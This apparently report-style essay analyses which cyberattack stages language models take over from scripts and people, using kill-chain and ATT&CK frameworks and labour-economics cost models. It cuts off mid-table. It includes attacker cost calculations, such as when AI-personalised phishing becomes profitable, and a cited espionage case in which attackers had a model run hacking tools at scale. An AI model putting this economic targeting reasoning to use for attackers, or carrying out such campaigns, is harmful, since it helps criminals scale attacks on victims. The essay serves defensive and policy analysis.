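# Which stages of a cyberattack AI takes over, and which conventional tools already automated

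## Attack stages, conventional tools and the meaning of displacement

A cyberattack is an attempt to break into computer systems or disrupt them, usually to steal, spy or extort money. It usually has several stages. The attacker has to pick a target, find a way in, keep that way open and then use it to achieve the attack's goal, and these jobs call for different skills and software.

Much of that software is old. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, were spreading without human help in the 1980s. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which machines found and exploited software flaws on their own from start to finish (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM agents security duality*). A good deal of the work in cyberattacks was therefore already automated before large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such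 as ChatGPT, came into use.

This makes it hard to tell what an attacker's AI model replaces. Displacement, a term from labour economics, means that a task moves from one performer to another. In a cyberattack, the performer can be a person, a language model, or conventional automation, which is software that carries out fixed, pre-written steps without a language model (a "script" for short). A language model may advise a person who then does the work, or it may act as an agent, choosing and carrying out actions over many steps and often running scripts to do so.

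### The attack chain

The attack chain is the ordered series of stages from choosing a target to profiting from it. The best-known version comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, in which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the US defence company Lockheed Martin adapted the "kill chain", a military targeting model, to computer intrusions. They had in mind long espionage campaigns like those the company's response team tracked between 2004 and 2010. They argued that antivirus software had already reduced the risk from automated worms, and that the larger danger now came from intruders working by hand over months or years. They described the process as a chain because an intruder must get through every stage, which means a defender needs to block only one.

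The table sets their seven stages beside the conventional tools that served each one before language models.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What conventional software already did | What it left to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets | Scanners listed exposed machines and flagged known faults; crawlers collected addresses from public websites | Judging which target was worth the effort |
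| Weaponization | Packs malicious code into something deliverable | Builder programs assembled the package; fuzzers, which feed software random input to find faults, sped up the search for new flaws | Turning a newly found flaw into a working attack |
| Delivery | Gets the package to the victim | Bulk mailers and phishing kits (ready-made imitation websites) reached millions of people | Writing to one particular person |
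| Exploitation | Makes the code run, through a software flaw or a person's mistake | Exploit frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made attacks, triggered known flaws; password-guessing software tried common passwords | Dealing with a system that did not match the library |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | Malware installed itself | Repairing an installation that failed |
| Command and control | Directs the compromised machines from outside | Botnet software passed one order to thousands of compromised machines | Finding a way around one particular network |
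| Actions on objectives | Steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines | Scripts copied files and encrypted disks; worms spread to neighbouring machines | Deciding which data mattered |

Conventional tools automated some stages of an attack more than others. Hutchins and colleagues already described weaponization as a job for an automated tool, whereas the malware in espionage campaigns needed an operator with "hands on the keyboard" once it was inside the target. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) still describes both attack and defence as largely human-directed, despite worms and botnets.

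An attack chain for crime needs one more step after the seventh stage, where espionage ends, because a thief still has to turn access into money. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley considers this much harder than it looks.

### ATT&CK, the finer catalogue

Seven stages are too coarse for counting what attackers do, so researchers often use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the US non-profit MITRE began in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the "why" of an attacker's action and a technique as the "how". For instance, obtaining login details is a tactic, and copying them from a compromised machine is one technique for it. According to MITRE's *Updates* for October 2026, the current version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 narrower sub-techniques for attacks on organisations' networks and cloud systems. It also lists 842 pieces of software, which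 suggests that attackers are already well equipped.

ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, unlike the phases of the kill chain, and a single intrusion may involve only some of them. A study that finds AI used under ten tactics therefore does not show that AI carried one attack through ten consecutive steps. MITRE also revises the categories. Its *Updates* for April 2026 split Defense Evasion into two tactics, Stealth and Defense Impairment, so counts by tactic from before and after that date are not exactly comparable.

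MITRE draws its entries mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, so the catalogue covers what investigators noticed and chose to publish. A count of techniques also does not measure labour, because a technique that takes a tool a second counts the same as one that takes a specialist weeks.

### What scripts do well and where they stop

A script suits work that is the same every time. Once it is written, running it against one more machine costs almost nothing. Herley bases an account of online crime on this property, classing bulk phishing and worms as "scalable" attacks because doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. Prices on criminal markets reflected this. In one market Herley cites, buyers paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand compromised machines in developed countries, or 10 to 18 cents each.

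Speed is often near its limit too. Lohn points out that software already scans networks automatically, that the network connection limits how fast stolen files can be transferred, and that encrypting a disk takes just as long whether an AI or a person starts it. In phishing, the slow part is waiting for somebody to fall for the message.

Scripts still need people to set them up and keep them working. Herley notes that setup and infrastructure cost money, and that a script that finds dozens of victims today won't necessarily find dozens more tomorrow. Defenders also keep changing their systems, so somebody has to keep updating the tools, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025), a review of AI in authorised break-in tests.

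Much of the criminal economy grew up around this upkeep. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, recount how sellers of hard-to-use tools first made money by helping customers operate them, then found it more profitable to sell the tool and the labour together as a service. Customers with hardly any technical skill could now rent a botnet, or buy access to a company that somebody else had already broken into. People did part of the work that looked automated to these customers. Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, interviewed people who ran "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a fee, and studied criminals' forums and chat channels. They found that the work was close to a dull office job of administering servers, fixing bugs and answering customers, and that boredom led some suppliers to burn out and withdraw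 their services.

Scripts fail when their targets vary. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) describes a traditional web scanner as a program that crawls a site and flags whatever matches its list of known signatures. It cannot judge which part of an unfamiliar application looks promising. Mayoral-Vilches works for a company that develops AI security agents, and so has an interest in contrasting them with conventional tools. Scripts also cannot interpret free text. A script can search ten thousand emails for a keyword, but it cannot tell which business deal in them is worth money.

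Unexpected errors also cause trouble. Happe and Cito mention misleading tool output, incomplete knowledge of the network and servers that crash during a test. A rule-based system keeps acting on outdated information about the network until somebody corrects it. Herley calls attacks that need this kind of attention "non-scalable", because their cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. He argues that most types of attack are non-scalable, including password guessing when it depends on personal details such as the name of the victim's dog.

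Nor does it help to run the same script again at a target that has already withstood it. Lohn writes the chance L that at least one attack gets through as

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

where n is the number of layers of defence, p is the chance that any one layer fails, and N is the number of independent attempts. Suppose there are ten layers and each fails 43 per cent of the time, as in one of Lohn's examples. A single attempt then succeeds about once in 4,600 tries, and five independent attempts raise the chance to about one in a thousand. A million independent attempts would be almost certain to succeed. A million copies of one worm are a different matter, because defences that hold against the first copy will typically hold against the rest, and N stays close to one.

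Lohn worries that AI could supply attempts that really differ from one another. By the same formula, however, about 25 such layers would bring the risk from a million independent attempts back below one in a thousand. Real defences are not equally strong or fully independent, and Lohn presents the model as a simplification.

### Three claims about what AI replaces

People who say that AI is automating a stage of an attack may mean that **AI replaces a script**. A model does the scanning or fills in the phishing template, and the older program falls out of use. Attackers have little to gain from this swap. Happe and Cito point out that a script is tedious to write but cheap to run, whereas a model-driven hacking tool takes fairly little work to create but costs a lot to run. Such tools were also less dependable in the studies they reviewed, from 2023 to 2025, where the same tool found different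 routes through the same test network on different runs. Hughes and colleagues studied criminal forums up to December 2025 and found that low-skilled users had little use for AI coding tools when ready-made scripts were available. The swap becomes worthwhile when the model can handle cases that the script couldn't, but then the model is doing work that used to need a person.

A separate claim is that **AI replaces a person doing work that scripts could not do**. Someone used to have to read the stolen email, interpret the strange error message and decide what to try next. If a model can do this well enough, some of Herley's non-scalable attacks become scalable, which would matter far more to potential victims than a slightly different scanner. Happe and Cito suspect that models suit this work because so much of penetration testing is recognising familiar patterns in messy information. They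 offer this as informed speculation, and one of them spent 13 years as a professional tester. Firmer evidence would be a task taking fewer human hours without worse results.

**AI may also replace the person who writes or runs the scripts**, while the scripts stay in use. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which tests open-source software for faults, is an example from the defenders' side. A fuzzer needs a "harness", a complicated piece of code that connects it to the software under test. Happe and Cito report that Google began using AI to write and test harnesses in August 2023, and by November 2024 had credited AI with helping to find 26 vulnerabilities. The fuzzer still did the fuzzing. Hughes and colleagues cite an espionage case from the AI company Anthropic in which attackers had a model run "commodity open source tools" for them at greater scale, although they also cite a rebuttal that points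 to a high failure rate. In both examples AI took over work around the conventional tools, which probably got more use as a result.

### Why "AI was used" establishes none of them

An investigator who finds a phishing email written by a language model cannot tell from the email what the model replaced. It may have replaced a stock template, a paid writer, or the work of whoever maintained the gang's phishing kit. It may also have replaced nothing, if the email was an extra one that nobody would otherwise have written.

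Tallies of AI use can count work done by conventional tools. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), from Google DeepMind, draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and sorts examples by stage. Its examples for the final stage include attempts to automate routine steps with ordinary browser-automation software. These count as AI use, but most likely the model wrote a script and the script carried out the steps.

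*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that end-to-end automation is technically feasible because AI models already support every phase of the kill chain. The premise is reasonable, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that AI can support attackers at several steps. But a model can support a stage without completing it, for example by drafting an email or summarising public information about a target. End-to-end automation may well be feasible, but tests of whole attacks would have to show it.

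The weakest version of the argument is *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at MIT Sloan and the security company Safe Security. Its subtitle claimed that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks are "AI-driven". (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Security researchers objected that the paper offered no proof (TechRadar, *Well, that is awkward*), and MIT Sloan took it down and promised a revised version (Techzine, *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*). Even a sound figure would not have settled whether AI had displaced conventional tools, because ransomware gangs had long since automated and outsourced much of their business.

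Products labeled "autonomous" need the same care. In 2025, XBOW, an AI system for penetration testing, topped a leaderboard for finding software flaws, and its makers said it required no human input. According to Mayoral-Vilches, the model directed existing security tools, scripted checks confirmed some of the findings, and a human team reviewed the reports, about 1,060 in all, before submitting them. The model had taken over a tester's decisions, but conventional tools and people still did part of the job.

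Evidence of displacement has to include a comparison with how attackers did the task before. The Google DeepMind framework makes one such comparison by considering how much time, effort and knowledge each stage has traditionally required. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, lists the thresholds at which its members treat a model's hacking ability as dangerous. Amazon's threshold counts only help that goes "beyond other publicly available research or tools". A capability test can make the comparison with a scripted baseline, which is the result that conventional tools achieve on the same task. If a model finds a flaw that an ordinary scanner would also have found, the test has shown that the model can match a conventional tool, perhaps at a higher price.

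## When a person, a script or a model is the cheapest performer

To study how automation affects a job, labour economists divide it into tasks and ask whether a person or a machine can complete each one at lower cost. The same method works for an attack chain, but with three performers to compare: a person, a script and a language model.

### Routine and non-routine tasks

The method owes much to *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003). Economists had noticed that firms with more computers also employed more educated workers, but could not explain what the computers did to cause this. Autor and colleagues treated work as a list of tasks and asked which ones a computer could do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, as the Jacquard loom of 1801 did when it wove patterns from punched cards. A task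 was non-routine if nobody understood the rules well enough to write them as code, even if people found the task easy. Their examples included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Machines can now do both, so the boundary between routine and non-routine tasks depends on the software available at the time.

In 2003 this was also roughly the boundary between scripts and people in a cyberattack. Trying a list of common passwords is routine, while working out why an unfamiliar server has crashed is not. Autor and colleagues also cite Herbert Simon's observation that controlling the environment can substitute for flexibility. A robot needs little flexibility to fit a windscreen if every car stops in the same place, and a script can handle a million machines if they all have the same software and settings.

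Their model puts the relationship into one equation:

Q = (R + C)¹⁻ᵝ × Nᵝ

Here Q is output, R is routine labour, C is computing, N is non-routine labour, and β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine labour. The model adds R and C together because a computer can replace a routine worker. As computing gets cheaper, pay for routine work has to fall too, or employers will switch to computers. The model multiplies the routine input by non-routine labour, so extra computing makes each hour of non-routine labour more productive but cannot fully make up for a shortage of it. If β is one half, four times as much routine input only doubles output when non-routine labour stays the same.

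Autor and colleagues tested the idea on US data from 1960 to 1998. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more non-routine analysis and communication, and this change was concentrated in the industries that computerised fastest. Their model could explain 60 per cent of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. This is good evidence about ordinary workplaces, but nobody has a comparable record of how criminals spend their working hours, so the model is only a way of reasoning about cyberattacks.

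### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

A language model can attempt tasks that nobody has written rules for, so sorting tasks into routine and non-routine no longer determines whether a person or a machine does them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a more general approach, in which each task goes either to labour or to capital (machines and software). *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) summarises two of the forces in that work. Automation has a displacement effect, because employers need fewer people for the tasks that machines take over. New tasks can increase the need for people if people do them better than machines.

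Automation also has a productivity effect. It makes the whole product cheaper, so people make more of it, which raises demand for labour in the remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) explain in *Automation and Polarization* that whether a group's wages fall depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose an attack takes ten hours of human work, eight for research and two for negotiation. If AI takes over the research, each attack needs only two hours of human work. A gang could then carry out the same number of attacks with 80 per cent less labour, or five times as many attacks with the same labour, which would mean five times as many victims. Displacement within each attack is the same either way, so measuring displacement alone would miss most of the harm.

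*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) expects AI to make attackers much more productive. It argues that a shortage of human labour has held attacks back, and that substituting AI for that labour could produce far more of them. This is plausible where labour was the constraint. If something else limits the operation, such as a shortage of people to move the stolen money, cheaper research will add much less.

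AI also creates new tasks. Someone has to check what a model produces, as human reviewers did for the XBOW system, and attacking AI systems themselves is a task that barely existed before.

### The assignment rule

Acemoglu and Loebbing compare a worker with a machine by dividing what each costs by how much each gets done. A person keeps a task when

w / a < r / b

where w is the person's hourly wage, a is the number of tasks the person completes in an hour, r is the hourly cost of the machine, and b is the number of tasks it completes in an hour. Each side is the cost of one completed task. Someone who earns $30 an hour and completes ten tasks costs $3 per task. A machine that costs $8 an hour and completes two costs $4 per task, so the person keeps the work despite being much more expensive by the hour.

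Low wages can therefore protect a task from automation even when a machine could do it. Acemoglu and Loebbing use this to help explain why US automation fell most heavily on middle-wage jobs. The lowest-paid work was often too cheap to be worth automating. They also cite a study which found that farms replaced labour with machinery after the end of the Bracero Program excluded about half a million Mexican farm workers from US agriculture. An attacker with access to very cheap labour likewise has less reason to pay for a model.

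Acemoglu and Loebbing's model has many types of worker but only one kind of capital. Extending it to cyberattacks means splitting capital into scripts and models. If K(x) is the cost of completing task x, the rule becomes:

choose the smallest of K_person(x), K_script(x) and K_model(x)

The cheapest performer can differ at every stage of the attack chain, and it can change when any of the three costs changes. Banerjee and colleagues use a similar rule for people and AI agents in a company. In the simplest version of their model, the performer with the lowest cost gets the whole task. People and AI agents share a task only if their costs are tied or an outside constraint applies, such as a rule that people must do a minimum share. Banerjee and colleagues also count the risk of errors as a cost, and they stress that being able to do a task does not by itself make an AI system the better choice.

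Acemoglu and Loebbing also distinguish between expanding automation to tasks that people used to do and deepening it, where machines get better at tasks they already did. A model that reads stolen email in place of a person expands automation, while one that writes a faster scanner deepens it. Both count as "AI-enabled", but the scanner displaces nobody, because people had already stopped scanning by hand.

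### The cost of one completed task

The price of a single attempt at a task in a cyberattack is a poor guide to what it costs to succeed, because attempts often fail and a failure can set the attacker back, for instance by alerting the defenders.

Let c be the cost of one attempt, p the chance that it succeeds, and D the extra cost of a failure. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs 1/p of them on average to get one success. One of these attempts succeeds, and the other 1/p − 1, which equals (1 − p)/p, fail. The attacker pays c for every attempt and D for every failure, so the expected cost of one completed task is

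K = c/p + D(1 − p)/p = (c + (1 − p)D) / p

When a script attempts a non-routine task, each attempt costs almost nothing but almost never works. In the formula, c is small but p is close to zero, so K is very large.

A hypothetical task shows how much D matters. Suppose a script costs $0.01 per attempt and succeeds 20 per cent of the time, a model costs $2 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and a person costs $30 and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. For now, these figures leave out the cost of building the script.

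| Cost of a failed attempt (D) | Script | Model | Person | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.05 | $2.50 | $31.58 | Script |
| $10 | $40.05 | $5.00 | $32.11 | Model |
| $1,000 | $4,000.05 | $252.50 | $84.21 | Person |

The script is cheapest when a failure costs almost nothing. The model becomes cheapest above about 65 cents per failure, and the person above about $147. The three performers are the same in every row. Attackers may therefore use scripts against millions of strangers, where a failure costs them nothing, but still want a skilled person to work inside one valuable network.

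Published cost comparisons usually cover only c. Mayoral-Vilches had five language models and human experts turn material from five security exercises into attack graphs, which are maps of the routes an attacker could take. The models cost between $0.05 and $0.64 per exercise, against $22.50 to $67.50 for a person at an assumed $45 an hour, which made the models 62 to 450 times cheaper. The more expensive models produced better graphs. The models would still be cheaper if they failed often, but the comparison leaves out the cost of checking the output and of acting on a wrong graph.

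Failed runs can also use more computing than successful ones. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested how well language models could attack AI systems, and found that successful runs typically cost between $0.002 and $6.06, while failed runs cost between $0.096 and $133.35. A model that cannot solve a problem may keep trying until something stops it. The formula can account for this if c is the cost of a successful run and D includes the extra cost of a failed one. Averaging only the successful runs would greatly understate the cost of using the model.

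Defenders can lower p by fixing flaws, or raise c and D by wasting the attacker's time. *Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) argues for judging decoy systems by the cost they impose on an attacker relative to their cost to the defender. In its proposed design, a returning attacker finds the same fake network, including the results of their earlier actions. In tests with five models, the design cut the defender's cost per session by about 63 per cent compared with a decoy run entirely by a language model. The tests did not measure the cost to attackers, which matters most for this formula.

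The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which is a strong assumption. Repeating a script against the same target adds little, as in Lohn's worm example, so it is safer to treat each attempt as being against a new target. The formula also treats the task in isolation, although a mistake at one stage of an attack can spoil the next.

### When a script pays for itself

Somebody has to build a script before anyone can use it. If it costs F to build and attackers use it n times, each use carries a share F/n of that cost. The cost of a completed task with a script is then

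K_script = (c + F/n + (1 − p)D) / p

Suppose a script costs $5,000 to build and $0.01 per use, while a model costs $2 per use and nothing to set up. If both succeed equally often and failures cost the same, p and D make no difference to the choice. The costs are equal when

0.01 + 5,000/n = 2, so n = 5,000/1.99 ≈ 2,513

The model is cheaper up to about 2,513 uses, after which the script is cheaper. The figures are invented, but they show why the same attacker might use a model for an unusual job and a script for a common one.

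If AI also helps programmers write scripts and the building cost falls to $500, the threshold drops to 500/1.99, or about 251 uses. For a job that comes up 1,000 times, the script's cost per use falls from $5.01 to $0.51, making it cheaper than the model, which costs $2 per use. AI has then taken over some of the programmer's work, and the result is more use of conventional automation.

Another option is a person who costs $30 per use and succeeds equally often. Before language models, the $5,000 script was cheaper than this person for jobs with about 167 uses or more, and the person was cheaper for rarer jobs. The $2 model is cheaper than the person for all of those rarer jobs. It is also cheaper than the script for jobs with between 167 and about 2,500 uses, until AI-assisted programming makes scripts the cheapest option again for most of them. The same technology can thus replace people,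 replace scripts and spread the use of scripts at the same time, depending on how often the job comes up.

The number of uses should count only those before the script needs repair, so a short-lived script may never reach its threshold. But a criminal who sells a tool to hundreds of customers can spread the building cost over all of them, and a free public tool costs its users nothing to build. With F at zero, the $0.01 script is cheaper than an equally reliable $2 model from the first use. This may be why Hughes and colleagues found that forum users with ready-made scripts had so little use for AI coding tools.

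Model prices also change quickly, so any claim that a model is cheaper than a script needs a date as well as a number of uses. Happe and Cito note that a million output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces) cost $60 with OpenAI's o1 model in January 2025 and $8 with its successor o3 five months later. The same fall would cut the invented model's price from $2 to about $0.27, and the $5,000 script would become cheaper only after about 19,500 uses instead of about 2,500. Happe and Cito add that total token use has been rising. If each task takes more tokens, some of the saving disappears.

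### Attacks that scale and attacks that need effort for each victim

Herley's distinction between scalable and non-scalable attacks applies the same reasoning to whole attacks. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, imagines two attackers: Carl, whose attacks are scalable, and Klara, who puts effort into each victim. In symbols, where C(N) is the cost of attacking N people:

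Carl: C(2N) < 2C(N)  
Klara: C(2N) = 2C(N)

Both attackers earn N × Y × V, where N is the number of targets, Y is the share who fall for the attack and V is the average amount each victim yields. Carl's rewards grow in proportion to the number of targets, while his costs grow more slowly. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Herley told the workshop where he presented the work, "In that case, you attack everyone as often as possible."

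A slide presentation of Herley's paper uses the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammer broke even, each email cost $0.000008. For the same $2,800, Klara could reach 386 people if she spent an hour of minimum-wage work on each. To match the spammer's income, she would need Y × V to be about 900,000 times as high as his.

Personalising the message helps, but not nearly that much. Herley cites an experiment in which 16 per cent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 per cent fell for a targeted one, 4.5 times the rate. Klara therefore has to look for richer victims, which works only if a few people are worth far more than the rest and she can identify them from outside.

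Profitable victims are hard to identify. In his later paper on cybercrime and scale, Herley supposes that one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and that an attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must then find a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) compares this to false positives in detection systems. Attackers waste effort on people who yield nothing, and as good victims become rarer, the fraction of them worth pursuing falls dramatically. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) similarly argues that a dog's name may occasionally give access to a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the names are worth.

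AI could change this calculation by making effort on each victim cheap. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that models wrote using people's public social media data, and estimated that each cost between $0.002 and $0.004 to generate. An hour of Klara's minimum-wage work costs $7.25, roughly 1,800 to 3,600 times as much as one email. She could now generate at least 700,000 personalised emails for the $2,800 that once paid for 386 hours of work. She would still have to collect the data, send the emails, deal with replies and turn any access into money.

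Even so, much poorer people become worth attacking. Suppose one target in a hundred falls for the email and failures cost nothing extra. An attacker who pays $7.25 per target needs $725 from each success to break even, while one who pays $0.004 needs only 40 cents. Choosing victims carefully also matters less. If a success is worth $100, an attacker who pays $0.004 per target breaks even with one success in 25,000. In Herley's example one person in 10,000 is a profitable victim, so Klara could write to everyone, much as Carl does, provided the other costs stayed equally small.

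According to the slide presentation's figures, personalising Carl's spam so that it worked 4.5 times as often would add at most $0.000028 to the income from each email, and the slides give a stricter limit of $0.00002. Even at $0.002, a model-written email costs about 70 times the higher limit. At those prices, a fixed template is still the cheapest way to send the lowest-value spam. AI is more useful for victims who are worth more than a fraction of a cent but less than the cost of an hour of somebody's time. The comparison is rough, because the 4.5 figure comes from a phishing experiment and the income figure from a spam campaign. The gap may also not last, since two or three more price falls as large as the one from o1 to o3 would close it.

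More attacks may not bring each attacker more profit. Herley argues that a scalable attack turns whatever it steals into a commodity, and that competition then drives the price down. He cites evidence that the value of hijacked computers had already fallen for this reason. Scalable attacks are also easy to notice, so they attract defenders as well as competitors. If thousands of criminals can send convincing personal emails, the stolen accounts will probably be worth less, and people may learn to distrust such emails. Criminals' earnings would then grow less than the number of people they attack.

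### How well the model fits attackers

Task-based models were developed for ordinary economies. Acemoglu and Loebbing assume that producers maximise profit, take market prices as given and trade until supply equals demand. Some criminal markets fit these assumptions fairly well, since sellers of stolen accounts compete on price. But many attackers are not in a market. A spy agency, for example, does not have to earn back what it spends on reading a minister's email. Herley separates financially motivated attackers, whose average gain must exceed their cost, from the others, who have often succeeded as soon as they get access.

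The assignment rule can still apply to attackers who aren't seeking profit if it counts hours instead of dollars. An agency with twenty skilled operators has limited time, so a model that frees some of it is valuable even if the agency never sells anything. The rule is harder to apply to hobbyists, who may count the hours as a benefit because they break into systems for fun. Boredom was a real drawback for the booter workers whom Collier and colleagues interviewed, but prices don't reflect it.

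Many tasks, such as deciding which of ten thousand files matters, have no going rate. Hijacked machines and stolen bank credentials do have market prices, and Herley reports credentials on sale for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. D is harder still to estimate, since after a failed attempt one criminal may lose a throwaway email account and another may go to prison. Wages are uncertain too. If the person in Mayoral-Vilches's comparison earned $2 an hour instead of the assumed $45, the model's cost advantage would shrink from between 62 and 450 times to between about 3 and 20 times.

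Attackers do not always choose the cheapest performer. Banerjee and colleagues describe their model as normative, meaning that it identifies the lowest-cost assignment and does not forecast what every organisation will do. Changing tools takes time, and a gang whose old methods still make money may see no reason to switch. Costs can show where attackers have an incentive to change methods, but confirming that they have done so requires evidence from observed attacks.

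Theft further complicates the cost comparison, because an attacker may use hijacked machines or somebody else's account with an AI service. A model that looks too expensive for a task at published prices may then cost the attacker almost nothing. But an attacker who uses stolen computing still gives up the chance to sell it or use it for something else. The supply is also unreliable, because the account stops working once its owner or the provider notices the bill.

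## Why linked steps are not automated one by one

Under the assignment rule, each task goes to whichever person or machine does it most cheaply, regardless of the effect on other tasks. But in an attack, the choice at one stage often affects the next. If a model gets the facts about a victim wrong, the email based on them is wasted, and a stolen password earns nothing if nobody can turn the access into money. Economic models of linked work imply that automation tends to arrive in blocks of adjacent steps. A machine can take over a step that a person does more cheaply because of the steps on either side of it.

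### One weak step spoils the product

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, took his title from the space shuttle Challenger. It had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind of them, the O-ring seals, malfunctioned at a low launch temperature. Kremer modelled production as a set of tasks that must all succeed for the product to have its full value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

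Y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here n is the number of tasks, with one worker for each, and B is output per worker if everybody performs perfectly. Each q is the average share of the product's value that remains after one worker's task. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins the product one time in twenty, or always lowers its value by 5 per cent. Ten tasks at 0.95 leave about 60 per cent of the full value, while nine perfect tasks and one at 0.5 leave half.

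Because the q's multiply, the gain from improving one task depends on all the others. If two gangs each raise a weak stage from 0.5 to 0.9, output rises by 36 per cent of the maximum for a gang whose other stages together preserve 90 per cent of the value, but by only 12 per cent of the maximum for one whose other stages preserve 30 per cent. Kremer used this to explain why highly skilled people tend to work in the same firms. By the same reasoning, a better tool for one stage of an attack should help attackers most when they are already competent at the other stages.

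Kremer also assumes that quantity cannot replace quality within a single production process, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one. But a firm can repeat the whole process as often as it likes. Bulk phishing relies on this repetition, and a campaign can make money even when nearly every attempt fails. A spy agency that wants the files of one ministry has far fewer chances.

In another version of the model, the tasks follow one another and a mistake destroys everything done so far. Late mistakes destroy more work than early ones, so the most reliable workers take the later stages. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who left the canvas and most of a figure to assistants and painted the face and hands himself. Similarly, an intruder who makes a mistake after weeks inside a network loses more than one whose first email goes unanswered. This suggests that attackers would keep people longest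 on delicate late work, though they scripted some late work, such as encrypting disks, long ago.

### What happens to the remaining human work

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

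For instance, a worker might spread six hours evenly over three tasks, with the quality of each proportional to the time spent on it. If a machine takes one task, the other two get three hours each instead of two. The quality of both rises by half, which multiplies output by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 if the quality of the automated task stays the same. Output rises as long as the machine does its task more than about 44 per cent as well as the worker did.

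Partial automation can thus make the person who does the remaining tasks more valuable, and Gans and Goldfarb show that this can raise that person's pay. They conclude that when tasks depend on one another, indices that add up the tasks a machine could do will overstate displacement. A gang that uses a model for its research might pay more for a good negotiator, because more of its earnings would depend on the negotiation.

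This protection can end suddenly. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay co-written by the economist Alex Imas, points out that a firm gains most from automating the last human task in a job, because it has to keep paying the wage until then. Jobs with few tasks are therefore at greater risk. Someone paid only to write phishing emails would be easier to replace than an operator who handles a whole intrusion.

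Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, reaches a similar result for a different reason. Doing one task can make people better at related ones, so workers may keep doing tasks that a machine could do in order to stay good at the rest. Automating the first few of these related tasks then has little or no effect on output, and automating the rest has a larger effect. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, also expects "lumpy" adoption, in which firms adopt a package of tools together instead of one at a time.

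### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the stage that limits the whole operation however cheap the other stages become. Jones (2007), in *The Weak Link Theory of Economic Development*, argues that a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output substantially if the inputs depend on one another. It follows that large improvements elsewhere may achieve little. In his lecture slides, Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a formula from the economists Jones and Tonetti for the extreme case in which a machine makes one input unlimited while the others stay fixed. Output is multiplied by

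(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the input's share of total cost and σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of GDP, so if σ is one half, even infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent.

In the earlier example of an attack that needs research and negotiation, research was 80 per cent of the cost. If σ is one half, unlimited research multiplies the number of attacks by five. If σ is one quarter, it multiplies them by about 1.7, and as σ approaches zero the gain disappears. The earlier calculation also gave a fivefold increase, but it did so by assuming that the people who used to do research could negotiate instead. If only one member of the gang can negotiate, and that person is already busy, unlimited research adds no attacks.

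### One human check for several steps

The order of tasks doesn't matter in Gans and Goldfarb's model, but it is central to the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026). In the latter, a step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if AI does it and the output goes unchecked into the next AI step.

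Steps are therefore automated only within a run of consecutive AI steps that ends with a human check. Demirer and colleagues call this run an "AI chain"; here it is called an "AI-run sequence" to avoid confusion with the attack chain. In one of their examples, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could do the three middle steps, with the data scientist checking only the draft report.

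If the check fails, the AI starts the sequence again. The expected human time for a sequence is

T = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₘ)

where t is the time a person needs to instruct the AI and check the final output once, and each q is the chance that the AI gets one of the m steps right. Adding a step lowers the chance that the whole run succeeds, but it adds no further check.

In an invented example, a job has three steps that take a person 10, 6 and 10 minutes. AI succeeds at them with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, and each check of its work takes a person 4 minutes. Taken alone, the middle step takes the person less time by hand (6 minutes) than with AI (4/0.6 ≈ 6.7 minutes on average). The first and last steps take less time with AI, at 4/0.9 ≈ 4.4 minutes each.

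| Arrangement | Human minutes per finished job |
|---|---|
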